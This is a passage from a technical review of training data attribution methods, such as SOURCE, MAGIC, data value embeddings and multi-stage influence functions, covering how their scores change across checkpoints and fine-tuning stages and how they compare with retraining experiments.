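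where the product multiplies later steps on the left. Unlike a TracIn term, this uses the test gradient from the end of training, and the product of curvature terms carries the example's push through the later steps.

Everything to the right of the test gradient, together with the learning rate, forms a vector that Wang and colleagues call the data value embedding. This vector does not depend on the test example, so once they have stored it, scoring a new test example takes only an inner product with that example's gradient. If a training example appears in several epochs, they add its embeddings.

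Computing the product directly would be far too slow for a large model. Wang and colleagues approximate each Hessian by a sum of outer products of gradients, which leads to a simpler formula for the embedding $e$:

$$e_i^{(s)} = \eta_s g_i - \eta_s\sum_{t>s}\;\sum_{j\in B_t}(g_j\cdot g_i)\,e_j^{(t)}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ at step $s$, and $g_j$ is the gradient of example $j$ in the later batch $B_t$. The calculation works backwards from the last step, where the embedding is the learning rate times the gradient.

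The formula also shows that later examples reduce an earlier example's effect when their gradients are similar to its own. Suppose a model trains on eleven copies of an image, one per step, at a learning rate of 0.1, and the image's gradient stays at 1. The last copy has an embedding of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, and the first 0.035. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which keeps more of its influence if few later texts cover the same subject.

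The method was tested on a small digit classifier by retraining it without individual images, either for the last epoch only or for all epochs. In both cases, the embeddings had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, while influence functions had a very weak one. An influence function gives the same score in both cases because it cannot represent which epochs the image was removed from.

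### Which periods of training matter most

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile. They averaged the scores in each batch and divided by the learning rate, so that a high learning rate would not by itself make a batch look important. They found three periods:

- **Warm-up.** Batches in a very brief period at the start had exceptionally high influence on the final model.
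- **Low basin.** Influence then dropped and stayed low through a much longer early-to-middle period.
- **Gradual ascent.** Later in training, influence rose steadily towards the end.

The proposed explanation is that gradients are large during warm-up and shrink quickly afterwards, so later training does not erase the early effects. In the basin, gradients are smaller but fairly steady, and later training on similar data gradually erases the effects. Batches near the end have high influence because little training follows them.

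To test whether these periods matter, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a method that selects batches whose gradients align with those of validation data. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout, and used less than a fifth of the computation. Selecting only in the initial high-influence period, which was less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit.

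This supports the finding about periods only indirectly, because the selection method compares gradients at the current step and does not use data value embeddings. The embeddings also assume plain stochastic gradient descent, which Wang and colleagues use as a stand-in for Adam.

### Dividing training into segments

Data value embedding needs gradient information from every step. SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, introduced, needs only a handful of checkpoints. (Juhan Bae also led the work on the proximal Bregman response.) It works as follows:

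1. Divide the run into segments and sort the checkpoints into them. Most of the experiments used six checkpoints in three segments, for early, middle and late training.
2. In each segment, average the curvature and the example's gradient over the checkpoints to get $\bar H$ and $\bar g$, and average the learning rate over the steps to get $\bar\eta$.
3. Estimate what the example's pushes in that segment amount to by the end of its $K$ steps: $r = (I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H})\,\bar H^{-1}\bar g$.
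4. Carry the result through each later segment by multiplying it by that segment's $S = e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}$.
5. Add the results from all the segments, take the inner product with the final test gradient and divide by the number of training examples.

In a direction with curvature $h$, step 3 multiplies the gradient by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta Kh})/h$. This factor is close to $1/h$ when the curvature is high and to $\bar\eta K$ when it is low. With one segment, SOURCE is therefore roughly a damped influence function that uses average gradients and curvature, with damping of $1/(\bar\eta K)$ set by the length of training.

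With several segments, an example's early effects can decay. Suppose there are two segments of 100 steps each at a learning rate of 0.01, and the curvatures are 1 and 10, as in the two-image example. By the end of the second segment, a push from the first segment keeps 37% of its size along the flatter direction and less than 0.01% along the steeper one.

SOURCE approximates the curvature with EK-FAC, so it cannot represent directions in which small changes grow. It takes as much compute as calculating influence functions at every checkpoint. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, so its compute depends on the number of segments rather than the number of checkpoints.

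### Results on unfinished and multi-stage models

Bae and colleagues evaluated the scores by retraining models on 100 random subsets of the training data and averaging the outputs over repeated runs. For each test example, they calculated the rank correlation across subsets between the averaged output and the sum of the subset's scores. The main comparison used subsets containing half the data. With scores from one training run, SOURCE beat TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. With scores averaged over ten runs, it was best on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse when the subsets lacked only one training example.

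Most of those models had trained almost to convergence, where influence functions should do well. For a harder test, Bae and colleagues corrupted part of the Concrete and FashionMNIST data and trained for only three epochs. This time TracIn beat influence functions, after doing worse in the earlier tests, and SOURCE beat both. The result is consistent with final gradients and curvature being a poor guide to a run that stopped early.

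In the multi-stage test, Bae and colleagues trained a network on images of digits rotated by four different angles, then on digits rotated by a fifth. They asked which images from the first stage affected the final model's behaviour on the fifth angle. They ran a similar test on PACS, a set of images in several visual styles.

SOURCE treated each stage as a segment, so it scored images at the end of the first stage and carried their effects through the second. Influence functions and TRAK could not separate the stages, so they used the combined data. SOURCE again did best. In the tests with unfinished or multi-stage training, its scores from one run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

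They also removed the images that each method ranked as most helpful to a test image, then retrained. Removing SOURCE's choices caused more misclassifications than removing the other methods' choices, especially when training was unfinished or had multiple stages. SOURCE's top rankings were therefore useful, as were its summed scores over random subsets.

### More accurate path scores and their cost

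Later methods approximate less of the training path. Diff-In, by Tan and colleagues, adds up the step-by-step changes in the gap between training runs with and without an example. It includes curvature by comparing gradients at nearby parameters instead of computing second derivatives directly. Tan and colleagues report that it agrees with retraining more closely than earlier methods did, but they compared only the 30 most influential examples in each setting, whose effects should be the easiest to distinguish from noise.

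Tan and colleagues also used Diff-In scores to undo the harm from corrupted training data without retraining. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a corrupted set of school mathematics problems. The correction raised performance by 8.2% over the corrupted model and brought it within 2.4 percentage points of full retraining.

MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, calculates the derivative exactly. If $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $s_t$ is the complete state of training at step $t$, including the optimizer's running averages, the score is

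$$a_i = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\partial L_{test}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}$$

The first factor is the effect of the state after a step on the final test loss, and the second is the direct effect of the example's weight on that step. For plain stochastic gradient descent, this sum equals the sum of Wang and colleagues' single-step estimates, calculated with the true Hessians. MAGIC calculates each step's contribution before adding them, so an analyst could keep the separate contributions and avoid the cancellation problem. A +5 from an early step in this sum is the effect that remains at the end of training, whereas a +5 in TracIn is the benefit at the time of the step.

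The correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 mentioned earlier were far above those of existing methods, which reached only 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Chen and colleagues measured MAGIC's accuracy again in two other training set-ups. The correlations were:

| Model | 1% of data removed | 5% of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

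The lower figures for the image classifier suggest that the first-order expansion fails sooner for it than for the language model. The language model's scores covered only fine-tuning from a fixed pretrained checkpoint, and the earlier results on the stability of fine-tuning give reason to expect the expansion to fit better in that case.

Scoring one test example with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. The calculation has to be repeated for every test example, so scoring 500 of them would take as much computing as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

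Chen and colleagues reduce this computation with a method called SPELL. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can score any weighted combination of test examples. SPELL chooses informative combinations and estimates the individual scores from the results. With 50 backward passes for 500 test examples, the correlation between the estimated scores and the effects of removing 1% of the training data was only 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model. With 100 passes, it rose to 0.45 and 0.55. SPELL was more accurate than other methods using the same number of passes, but near-perfect accuracy still required one pass per test example.

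### What more training does to a path score

Training the digit classifier for another ten epochs adds terms to a training example's TracIn score without changing the existing ones. In the regression, extending training from θ = 1 to θ = 2 changed A's total from 0.25 to 0. Once training has nearly converged, the new terms are tiny, so the total barely changes. The effect of removing an example may still change, for instance if the classifier goes on learning from a near copy of it.

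For data value embedding, SOURCE and MAGIC, more training changes the old terms too, because the test gradient comes from a different model and each earlier effect passes through more steps. With SOURCE, the developer can reuse earlier calculations by adding the new training as another segment, multiplying the old results by that segment's $S$ and using the new test gradient. Wang and colleagues similarly compute embeddings for several intermediate checkpoints in parallel and combine them into embeddings for the final model.

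Wang and colleagues' results show how much influence scores can depend on where training stops. At successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, data from the warm-up lost much of its influence but still had more than later data. Data from the basin also lost influence, and eventually had less than data that came later. The last batches therefore have high influence partly because of where training stopped. If training had continued on similar data, many of them would probably have lost influence too.

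They also tracked the most influential training texts for one test text, about a military video game, as GPT-2 trained for three epochs on Wikipedia articles. The training set contained an exact copy of the test text. The copy ranked first after the second and third epochs, as one would hope. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war ranked above it, because the model had seen the copy during the low-influence period.

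### Distance to the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues build the endpoint into the score itself. They ask how far each example moved a language model towards its final parameters, $\theta^*$, so they don't have to choose a test set. If $\Delta_t$ is the change in parameters at step $t$, the score of the whole batch is the fall in squared distance:

$$\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\|\Delta_t\|^2$$

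Added over the run, the batch scores equal the squared distance between the initial and final parameters, much as the idealised TracIn scores equal the fall in test loss. To divide a batch's score among its examples, they treat training as plain stochastic gradient descent. If example $i$ contributes $\Delta_{t,i}$ to the step, its score is

$$a_i = 2\Delta_{t,i}\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\Delta_{t,i}\cdot\Delta_t$$

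The public Pythia models have checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for most of training. Nishida and colleagues therefore compute the example's step at the checkpoint before it, $\theta_c$, and replace $\Delta_t$ with the whole change up to the next checkpoint, $\theta_{c'}$. The approximation simplifies to

$$a_i \approx 2\Delta_{c,i}\cdot\left(\theta^*-\frac{\theta_c+\theta_{c'}}{2}\right)$$

In other words, it measures how well the example's step points from the middle of the interval towards the final parameters.

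The researchers tested the approximation by retraining three intervals of Pythia-70M and saving every step. The Spearman correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.59 for steps 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for steps 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for steps 100,000 to 101,000. The parameters change more between early checkpoints, so early rankings are the least reliable. Exact tests on larger models would have required too many resources.

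### From literature to science and computing

Nishida and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B for their main analysis. In each interval, they sampled 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas and looked at the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest. In the first half of training, texts on science and computing made up a large share of the lowest scorers. Later their share fell and the share of books and literature rose. Among the highest scorers, the share of science and computing texts tended to grow.

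The pattern was less uniform across model sizes. Models with at least 410 million parameters showed a similar shift among the lowest scorers. In the two smaller models, science and computing texts became more common among the lowest scorers towards the end of training. Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models may go through the same phases more slowly. They found no single pattern among the highest scorers across all six sizes. Runs with different seeds mostly agreed, apart from one in which training had failed.

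The shift from literature to science and computing did not appear consistently under a TracIn-style score, which compared each text's gradient with the gradient of the loss on held-out texts from one subject area. The ranking depended heavily on the area. The shift describes the model's route through parameter space, but it may not show which texts improve performance at each stage.

### Changing the endpoint

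In the endpoint test, Nishida and colleagues tried four replacements for the final checkpoint. They rescored the same texts from five intervals, beginning at steps 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 115,000 and 130,000. The table shows the average agreement with the original scores.

| Endpoint | Spearman correlation | Top-5% overlap | Intervals after the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | −0.554 | 0.064 | 4 of 5 |
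| Step 70,000 | −0.174 | 0.316 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 120,000 | 0.566 | 0.680 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 | 0.972 | None |

The much earlier endpoints gave markedly different rankings, but most of the change in the correlations may come from intervals after the chosen endpoint. If the ranking reversed completely in each of those intervals and stayed the same in all the others, the average correlations would be −0.6, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, very close to the measured values.

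The top-5% overlaps suggest that some rankings also changed in intervals before the endpoint. When the endpoint was step 30,000, the only earlier interval was the one from step 10,000. Even if all the overlap came from that interval, at most 32% of the texts in its top 5% could have been on the original list.

The near-perfect agreement at step 140,000 also comes from a mild test, which moves the endpoint by only the last 2% of training, when the learning rate had been decaying for a long time. Training for many more steps, or at a higher learning rate, could move the parameters much further. The scores of the texts seen last would then be the most likely to change, because when the model is already close to its endpoint, even a small shift in that endpoint can greatly change the direction towards it. The test did not include those texts, since its latest interval began 13,000 steps before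 the end.

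## When the further training uses new data

Developers of large models usually continue training on different data. They pretrain a language model on general text, then fine-tune it on example instructions and answers (instruction tuning) or train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

Suppose the developer of the digit classifier fine-tunes it on photographs of house numbers. The old images no longer appear in the loss, so two runs, one originally trained with a given image and one without it, see the same new photographs and differ only in where they start. The image can affect the final model only through that starting point. When further training uses the original data, leaving the image out also removes its effect on the updates at every pass.

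Scores computed before fine-tuning describe the pretrained model. Recomputing them at the fine-tuned parameters indicates what would happen if the developer added an old image to the new training data. Estimating how pretraining on the image affected the fine-tuned model requires the image's gradient from the pretrained model, the test gradient from the fine-tuned model, and some account of how fine-tuning connects the two.

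### From a pretraining example to a fine-tuned prediction

Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), who are not the group that developed SPELL, derive such a score in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*. Let $W$ be the parameters shared by both stages, $U$ the parameters used only in pretraining, usually the last few layers, and $\Theta$ the parameters added for the new task. The average pretraining loss is $P(W,U)$ and the average fine-tuning loss is $F(W,\Theta)$. In the simpler of their two cases, fine-tuning freezes $W$ and trains only $\Theta$.

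The derivation starts with the effect of a pretraining example on the pretrained parameters. If its weight in the loss rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the shared parameters move at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon} = -\big[H_P^{-1} g_i\big]_W$$

where $g_i$ is the example's gradient, $H_P$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and the subscript means that only the entries for $W$ are kept. This is the same step as in the ordinary influence function.

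Next comes the effect on the fine-tuned parameters. Fine-tuning ends where the gradient of $F$ with respect to $\Theta$ is zero, and this must hold both before and after $W$ moves. Writing $F_{\Theta\Theta}$ and $F_{\Theta W}$ for the blocks of second derivatives,

$$F_{\Theta\Theta}\,\frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} + F_{\Theta W}\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\Theta}{d\varepsilon} = -F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}F_{\Theta W}\,\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon}$$

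Finally, the test loss changes through both $W$ and $\Theta$. Adding the two effects, and reversing the sign so that helpful examples score positive, gives

$$a_i = \Big(\nabla_W L_{test} - F_{W\Theta}F_{\Theta\Theta}^{-1}\nabla_\Theta L_{test}\Big)^{\top}\big[H_P^{-1}g_i\big]_W$$

The subtracted term accounts for the new layers adapting to the change in $W$. If they can undo the change completely, the score is zero. For example, if a model predicts $\Theta W$ and $W$ halves, fine-tuning doubles $\Theta$ and the prediction stays the same.

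### When fine-tuning also moves the pretrained parameters

If fine-tuning also updates $W$, the pretrained values are only a starting point and may not affect the result. Chen and colleagues point out that with a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, every starting point leads to the same solution.

In the one-parameter regression, pretraining on A and B gives θ = 2, and pretraining without A gives θ = 3. If the developer then fine-tunes to convergence on points with $y = 5$, both models end at θ = 5, so the effect of having pretrained on A is zero. Grad-Dot recomputed at θ = 5 still gives A a score of 12 for the old test point, because another step on A would lower the loss on that point. If fine-tuning stops after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, some of the effect remains, and the two models are 0.37 apart.

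Chen and colleagues argue that deep networks behave differently from the convex case, since they have many minima and fine-tuning tends to find one near the start. They build this into the objective by assuming that fine-tuning minimises

$$F(W,\Theta) + \alpha\,\|W-\bar W\|^2$$

where $\bar W$ are the pretrained parameters and α is a small constant. When the two stages share all their parameters, as in most language models, the same kind of derivation gives

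$$a_i = g_{test}^{\top}\;2\alpha\,(H_F+2\alpha I)^{-1}\;H_P^{-1}g_i$$

with $g_{test}$ and $H_F$ taken from the fine-tuned model, and $H_P$ and $g_i$ from the pretrained one. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, a fraction $2\alpha/(h+2\alpha)$ of the example's push survives. Chen and colleagues used α = 0.01, so a flat direction keeps the whole push, a curvature of 0.02 leaves half of it, and a curvature of 1 leaves about 2%. As α goes to zero, the score vanishes along every direction with positive curvature, which is the right answer for the convex case.

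Further training can change the ranking of training examples because their influence survives more along some directions than others. The two images compared earlier, with gradients (1, −3) and (2, 0), have influence scores of 2.3 and 4. If the new data give the loss a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and none along the second, and the test gradient stays at (2, −1), the two-stage scores are 0.34 and 0.08, which reverses the ranking. The second image's score falls further because its gradient lies entirely along the first parameter, which fine-tuning has relearned from the new data.

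The formula's weak point is α, which stands in for the length of fine-tuning but does not appear in actual training. By the rough conversion between damping and steps given earlier, α = 0.01 corresponds to about 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Along a direction with curvature 1, the formula leaves 2% of a push, but 5,000 steps of gradient descent would remove practically all of it. SOURCE's exponential factors follow gradient descent more closely.

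Some evidence suggests that the closeness assumption is reasonable for language models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, even when all of them are trainable. But the number of changed parameters doesn't measure how far they move or how curved the new loss is, and the formula depends on both.

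### How the two-stage score did in tests

Chen and colleagues pretrained small convolutional networks on some classes and fine-tuned them on 5,000 images from the others. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained on birds and frogs and fine-tuned on the other eight classes. For MNIST, they pretrained on the digits 0 to 3. They removed pretraining images one at a time and compared the actual change in total test loss with the predicted change.

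| Data and method | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shared layers frozen | 0.62 |
| MNIST, shared layers frozen | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, shared layers updated | 0.40 |
| MNIST, shared layers frozen, all curvature left out of the score | 0.17 |

These figures are respectable for single images, and the last row suggests that the curvature is worth computing. But the test was easier than it looks, because after removing an image, Chen and colleagues restarted from the original trained weights instead of a fresh network. On MNIST, they also ran only 100 steps of each stage. The correlations therefore reflect how sensitive a finished two-stage model is to removing an image more than how much the image contributed to it. Starting from the old weights also keeps the new solution close to the old one, which the method assumes.

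The scores changed in size as expected. With frozen layers, the average absolute score was 0.055 when the fine-tuning task was the same as the pretraining task, and 0.025 when it was telling cars from deer. With updated layers, tripling both the fine-tuning examples and the steps lowered the average from 0.22 to 0.15. Neither result shows whether the ranking of the examples changed.

The practical gain was small. Removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the new task from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%. Differences of this size could easily come from the random seed.

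Chen and colleagues also scored sentences from the pretraining data of ELMo, a 94-million-parameter language model, for their influence on a classifier of political tweets. For a tweet about Jeb Bush's tax cuts in Florida, the most influential of 1,000 random sentences was about Gordon Brown and the handover of security in five provinces. It is hard to tell whether this is a subtle connection or noise. Scoring each sentence took 0.94 seconds, so scoring all 30 million sentences in the corpus would have taken about 326 days on the same hardware.

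### Instruction-tuned language models

A 2025 extension of the two-stage score uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature, which makes the score feasible to compute for larger language models. It includes case studies on dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters. These can show what kind of text ranks highly, but showing that those texts caused the model's answer requires removal experiments. As in SOURCE, later training can reduce an example's influence under the EK-FAC approximation but never increase it.

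In the largest application, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. It took the document gradients and the curvature from the base models, and the test gradients from the versions after supervised instruction tuning, because those answer questions much better. It made a stronger simplification by using the identity matrix for the fine-tuning stage. In the two-stage formula, this replaces $2\alpha(H_F+2\alpha I)^{-1}$ with $I$, which assumes that instruction tuning fully preserves the parameter changes caused by each pretraining document.

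The rankings look sensible. The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that explain the calculation or contain code for it often ranked near the top. A ranking unrelated to the tuned model would be unlikely to produce these results. But documents about slopes would probably rank highly for the base model too, so the results do not show how much instruction tuning changed the order.

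Ruis and colleagues checked their scores by retraining, but only for fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 examples scored as most helpful, the model's accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed examples at random. They call the same test on pretraining data "incredibly computationally expensive". Cohere trained the larger model further before releasing it, so the scores are for a version one training stage earlier than the public one.

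### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared rankings of pretraining examples before and after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The nearest comparison is of scores for fine-tuning examples. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used TRAK to score 4,656 Wikipedia passages, once on pretrained GPT-2 and once after fine-tuning it on those passages. They tested how well the summed scores predicted the outputs of models fine-tuned on random subsets. The rank correlation was 0.18 for scores computed before fine-tuning and 0.16 for scores computed after. Fine-tuning on the top-scoring 60% of passages worked about equally well with either set of scores, and better than fine-tuning on randomly chosen passages.

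Old scores were thus no worse than new ones for this purpose. The two rankings may still have disagreed, because two lists that each correlate weakly with the truth can be nearly identical or almost unrelated. Zhang and colleagues also found that TRAK did better than chance on small classifiers with random, untrained parameters. Part of a score evidently reflects the data and the network's design, and that part could persist through any amount of fine-tuning.

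An earlier result is less encouraging about transferring scores between tasks. Kocijan and Bowman (2020) used influence scores to choose subsets of SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference, and fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on each subset. They then measured its performance on MNLI, a similar set drawn from more varied sources. Subsets of only helpful examples and subsets of only harmful ones both led to significantly worse performance than random subsets. Choosing examples by score clearly had an effect, but Kocijan and Bowman could not explain it.

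Studies of whole groups of data strongly suggest that pretraining still matters after fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models whose pretraining data differed in its discussion of AI. It gave all four the same instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then trained them on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The models pretrained on positive discussion of AI remained more aligned than the baselines. *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022) traced some mistakes of fine-tuned image models to particular classes in the pretraining data.

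The same holds for reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess-playing language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They found that the loss at the end of pretraining predicted performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. *Echo Chamber* (2025) varied the mixture of pretraining data and reports that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours the model has already learned. These results are evidence against the convex picture in which the model forgets its starting point, but they concern whole datasets and don't show whether individual texts keep their rank. Researchers who have attributed reinforcement learning to single examples, such as Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score the answers that the model generated during that stage.

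### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment is feasible at small scale. Sindlinger and colleagues have already retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with between 68 million and 5.6 billion training tokens. A researcher could divide a corpus of that size into 50 groups of documents and pretrain 200 models, each on a random half of the groups. They would then fit a regression across the models to estimate how much each group lowers the loss on a fixed set of test texts.

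The researcher would next make three copies of every model and train one on instructions, one with reinforcement learning, and one on the model's own pretraining data, all for the same number of steps. Repeating the regression after each kind of training would give new estimates for the same 50 groups. The rank correlation between the old and new estimates, corrected for noise with extra seeds, would measure how much the order of the real contributions changes. The copies trained on their own pretraining data would show how much of that change comes from training longer.

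The researcher would then compute three sets of attribution scores for a model trained on the whole corpus, one at the pretrained checkpoint, one at the fine-tuned checkpoint, and one with the two-stage formula. Each group's total score would be compared with the effect measured after fine-tuning. If the groups' contributions keep their order through fine-tuning but the scores from the pretrained checkpoint do not match them, the problem is the scoring method. If the order changes, a score that ignores the fine-tuning data is unlikely to predict the contributions.

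Every model has to be scored on the same test texts. If each model were scored on its own answers, a change in the answers would be mistaken for a change in the documents' influence. Reinforcement learning needs the most seeds, because the model generates its own training examples, and removing a group of documents changes what it later trains on. A two-stage score whose curvature comes from one recorded set of answers would miss the part of the effect that comes from this change in training examples.

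## What stable attributions require of a method

An attribution method is stable if it gives similar scores at different checkpoints, and accurate if its scores match the real effects of training examples. A method can have either property without the other.

Suppose a developer gives higher scores to training texts whose embeddings, lists of numbers assigned by a separate model, are closer to the test text's embedding. The embedding model is fixed, so the scores are the same at every checkpoint, whatever the language model learns. The scores measure how similar each training text is to the test text, which may have little to do with how the training text affects the language model.

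A perfectly accurate score must change whenever the true effects change. In the family-tree network, retraining confirmed that the dog's effect on the sparrow changed sign, so a constant score would have been wrong for part of the run.

There is a limit to how accurate constant scores can be. If the true effects at two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, no single set of scores can have a correlation with both that is higher than

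$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

The best compromise points halfway between the two vectors of effects. If the effects are unrelated, the limit is 0.71, and if they reverse completely, it is 0.

### Drift as error and drift as information

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, treat instability in attribution scores as error. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 0s from 1s, or handwritten As from Bs, and changed only the initial parameters, the data order or the batch size. The Spearman correlation between two models' influence-function scores was below 0.07 in every case. They argue that a score depends on the state of the model, so the useful quantity is its average over the states that training might reach. They interpret TracIn as such an average, of Grad-Dot scores over checkpoints, which would make the differences between checkpoints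 sampling variation.

A practical reason for this view is that deleting harmful examples and retraining produces a new model, and scores that hold for only one state of a model are a poor guide to the new one.

Lee and colleagues treat drift in the scores as information about when each example matters. They compare the scores to physical quantities that peak when a material changes phase, and suggest using peaks in the scores to find when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. Averaging the scores over checkpoints would erase those peaks.

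The two positions are compatible if scores are averaged over runs at the same stage of training. This removes differences between runs and keeps changes that recur in all of them, but it can blur a change that happens at different times in different runs. If a score peaks at epoch 8 in half the runs and at epoch 12 in the rest, the average has two peaks of about half the height. Comparing runs at equal loss instead of equal epochs may help.

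### A stated target

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that an attribution method is incomplete until its user decides what gets the credit (an example wherever it appears, or one appearance at one step), what happens to the later training data, and which outcome to evaluate. To predict the effects of further training, a developer must also state the length, data and optimizer of that training.

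The choice about later data matters most in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples. After giving an early example less weight, a researcher can replay the recorded data or let the altered model generate new data. Rege describes a case in which these two approaches give effects with opposite signs.

Without a stated target, it is also unclear what counts as an accurate score. Nguyen and colleagues averaged scores over 50 small digit classifiers and found that no method they tested gave average scores that correlated with the average effect of retraining. The same scores correlated considerably with the effect of training on the example for one more step, apart from differences in sign convention.

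A developer must also choose between one particular model and the training procedure in general. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ of a model's output $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is seed noise, which no method can predict from the data. Averaging perfect predictions for single models over seeds would give perfect predictions for the procedure, but predictions for single models can't be recovered from that average.

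### A checkpoint near convergence, or a correction

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that this minimum need not be unique. If the learning rate decays suitably and training settles into any local minimum, then under some further conditions the exact derivative of the training run approaches the influence function, apart from a component along flat directions. In a test on the Concrete data, the correlation between the changes predicted by the exact derivative and by the influence function reached about 90% late in training, and it was higher with smaller learning rates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the exact derivative to grow without limit if training settles at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction.

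Waiting for convergence takes training time and rules out scores for the early stages. It can also make even a poor method look stable, because the parameters barely move once the learning rate is almost zero, so scores at the last few checkpoints are nearly the same. A fair test of stability compares checkpoints between which the model has changed appreciably.

The alternative is a method that accounts for unfinished training, such as SOURCE or MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one GPU for a single CIFAR-10 test image. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long, but their running time barely increases with more test images.

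### Averaging over runs

If scores from different runs contain independent noise, averaging $k$ runs raises their reliability from $r$ to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If scores from a single run have a reliability of 0.5, averaging four runs raises it to 0.8, and averaging twenty raises it to 0.95. K and Søgaard tested averaging on the 0s and 1s by comparing the average scores from two separate groups of 20 models.

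| Score | Spearman, single models | Spearman, averages of 20 | Top-10% overlap, single models | Top-10% overlap, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.05 | 0.13 | 17% | 26% |
| Influence function | 0.04 | 0.00 | 29% | 29% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.60 | 0.75 | 58% | 87% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.90 | 0.99 | 62% | 89% |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.75 | 0.94 | 62% | 82% |

Averaging helped the gradient products but not influence functions. The leave-one-out effects should have reached roughly 0.5 according to the formula, so their noise was probably not the simple kind it assumes. A few models with extreme values could dominate an average. K and Søgaard also found that small changes in damping altered their influence scores a lot.

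K and Søgaard then tested the averaged scores for accuracy. They added a small trigger to some training images, gave them the wrong label, and checked whether the scores attributed errors on triggered test images to those training images. Every averaged score passed on the 0s and 1s, but only TracIn and Grad-Cos passed on the letters. Grad-Dot failed there even though its averages from the two groups of models had a rank correlation of 0.98. K and Søgaard note that the least sensitive methods did worst in this test, but Grad-Cos was among the least sensitive and passed on both datasets.

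Averaging measured effects takes far more computing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example barely changes the distribution of trained models. Suppose a test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an image raises its average by 0.01. It would then take about 800 independent runs with the image and 800 without it to make that effect twice its standard error.

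Panda and colleagues suggest scoring an example by how easily someone could tell from the result of training whether it was in the training data. If the losses with and without the example are normally distributed with equal spread, the score is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation. In this case the score is 0.1, and someone shown the loss from one run could guess correctly only 52% of the time. Their algorithm, f-INE, estimates the score from gradient products collected during a single run. This avoids much retraining, but more than one run is needed to measure how the scores vary with the initial parameters.

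### Enough precision

Developers often run large models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. The 32-bit format fp32 keeps about seven, but uses more memory and time. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares gradients in the two formats at the outputs of the lowest 12 layers of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model. For text prompts of about 2,260 tokens, the cosine similarity between the bf16 and fp32 gradients ranged from −0.47 to 0.36. A developer who switched formats between checkpoints could mistake the difference between formats for drift.

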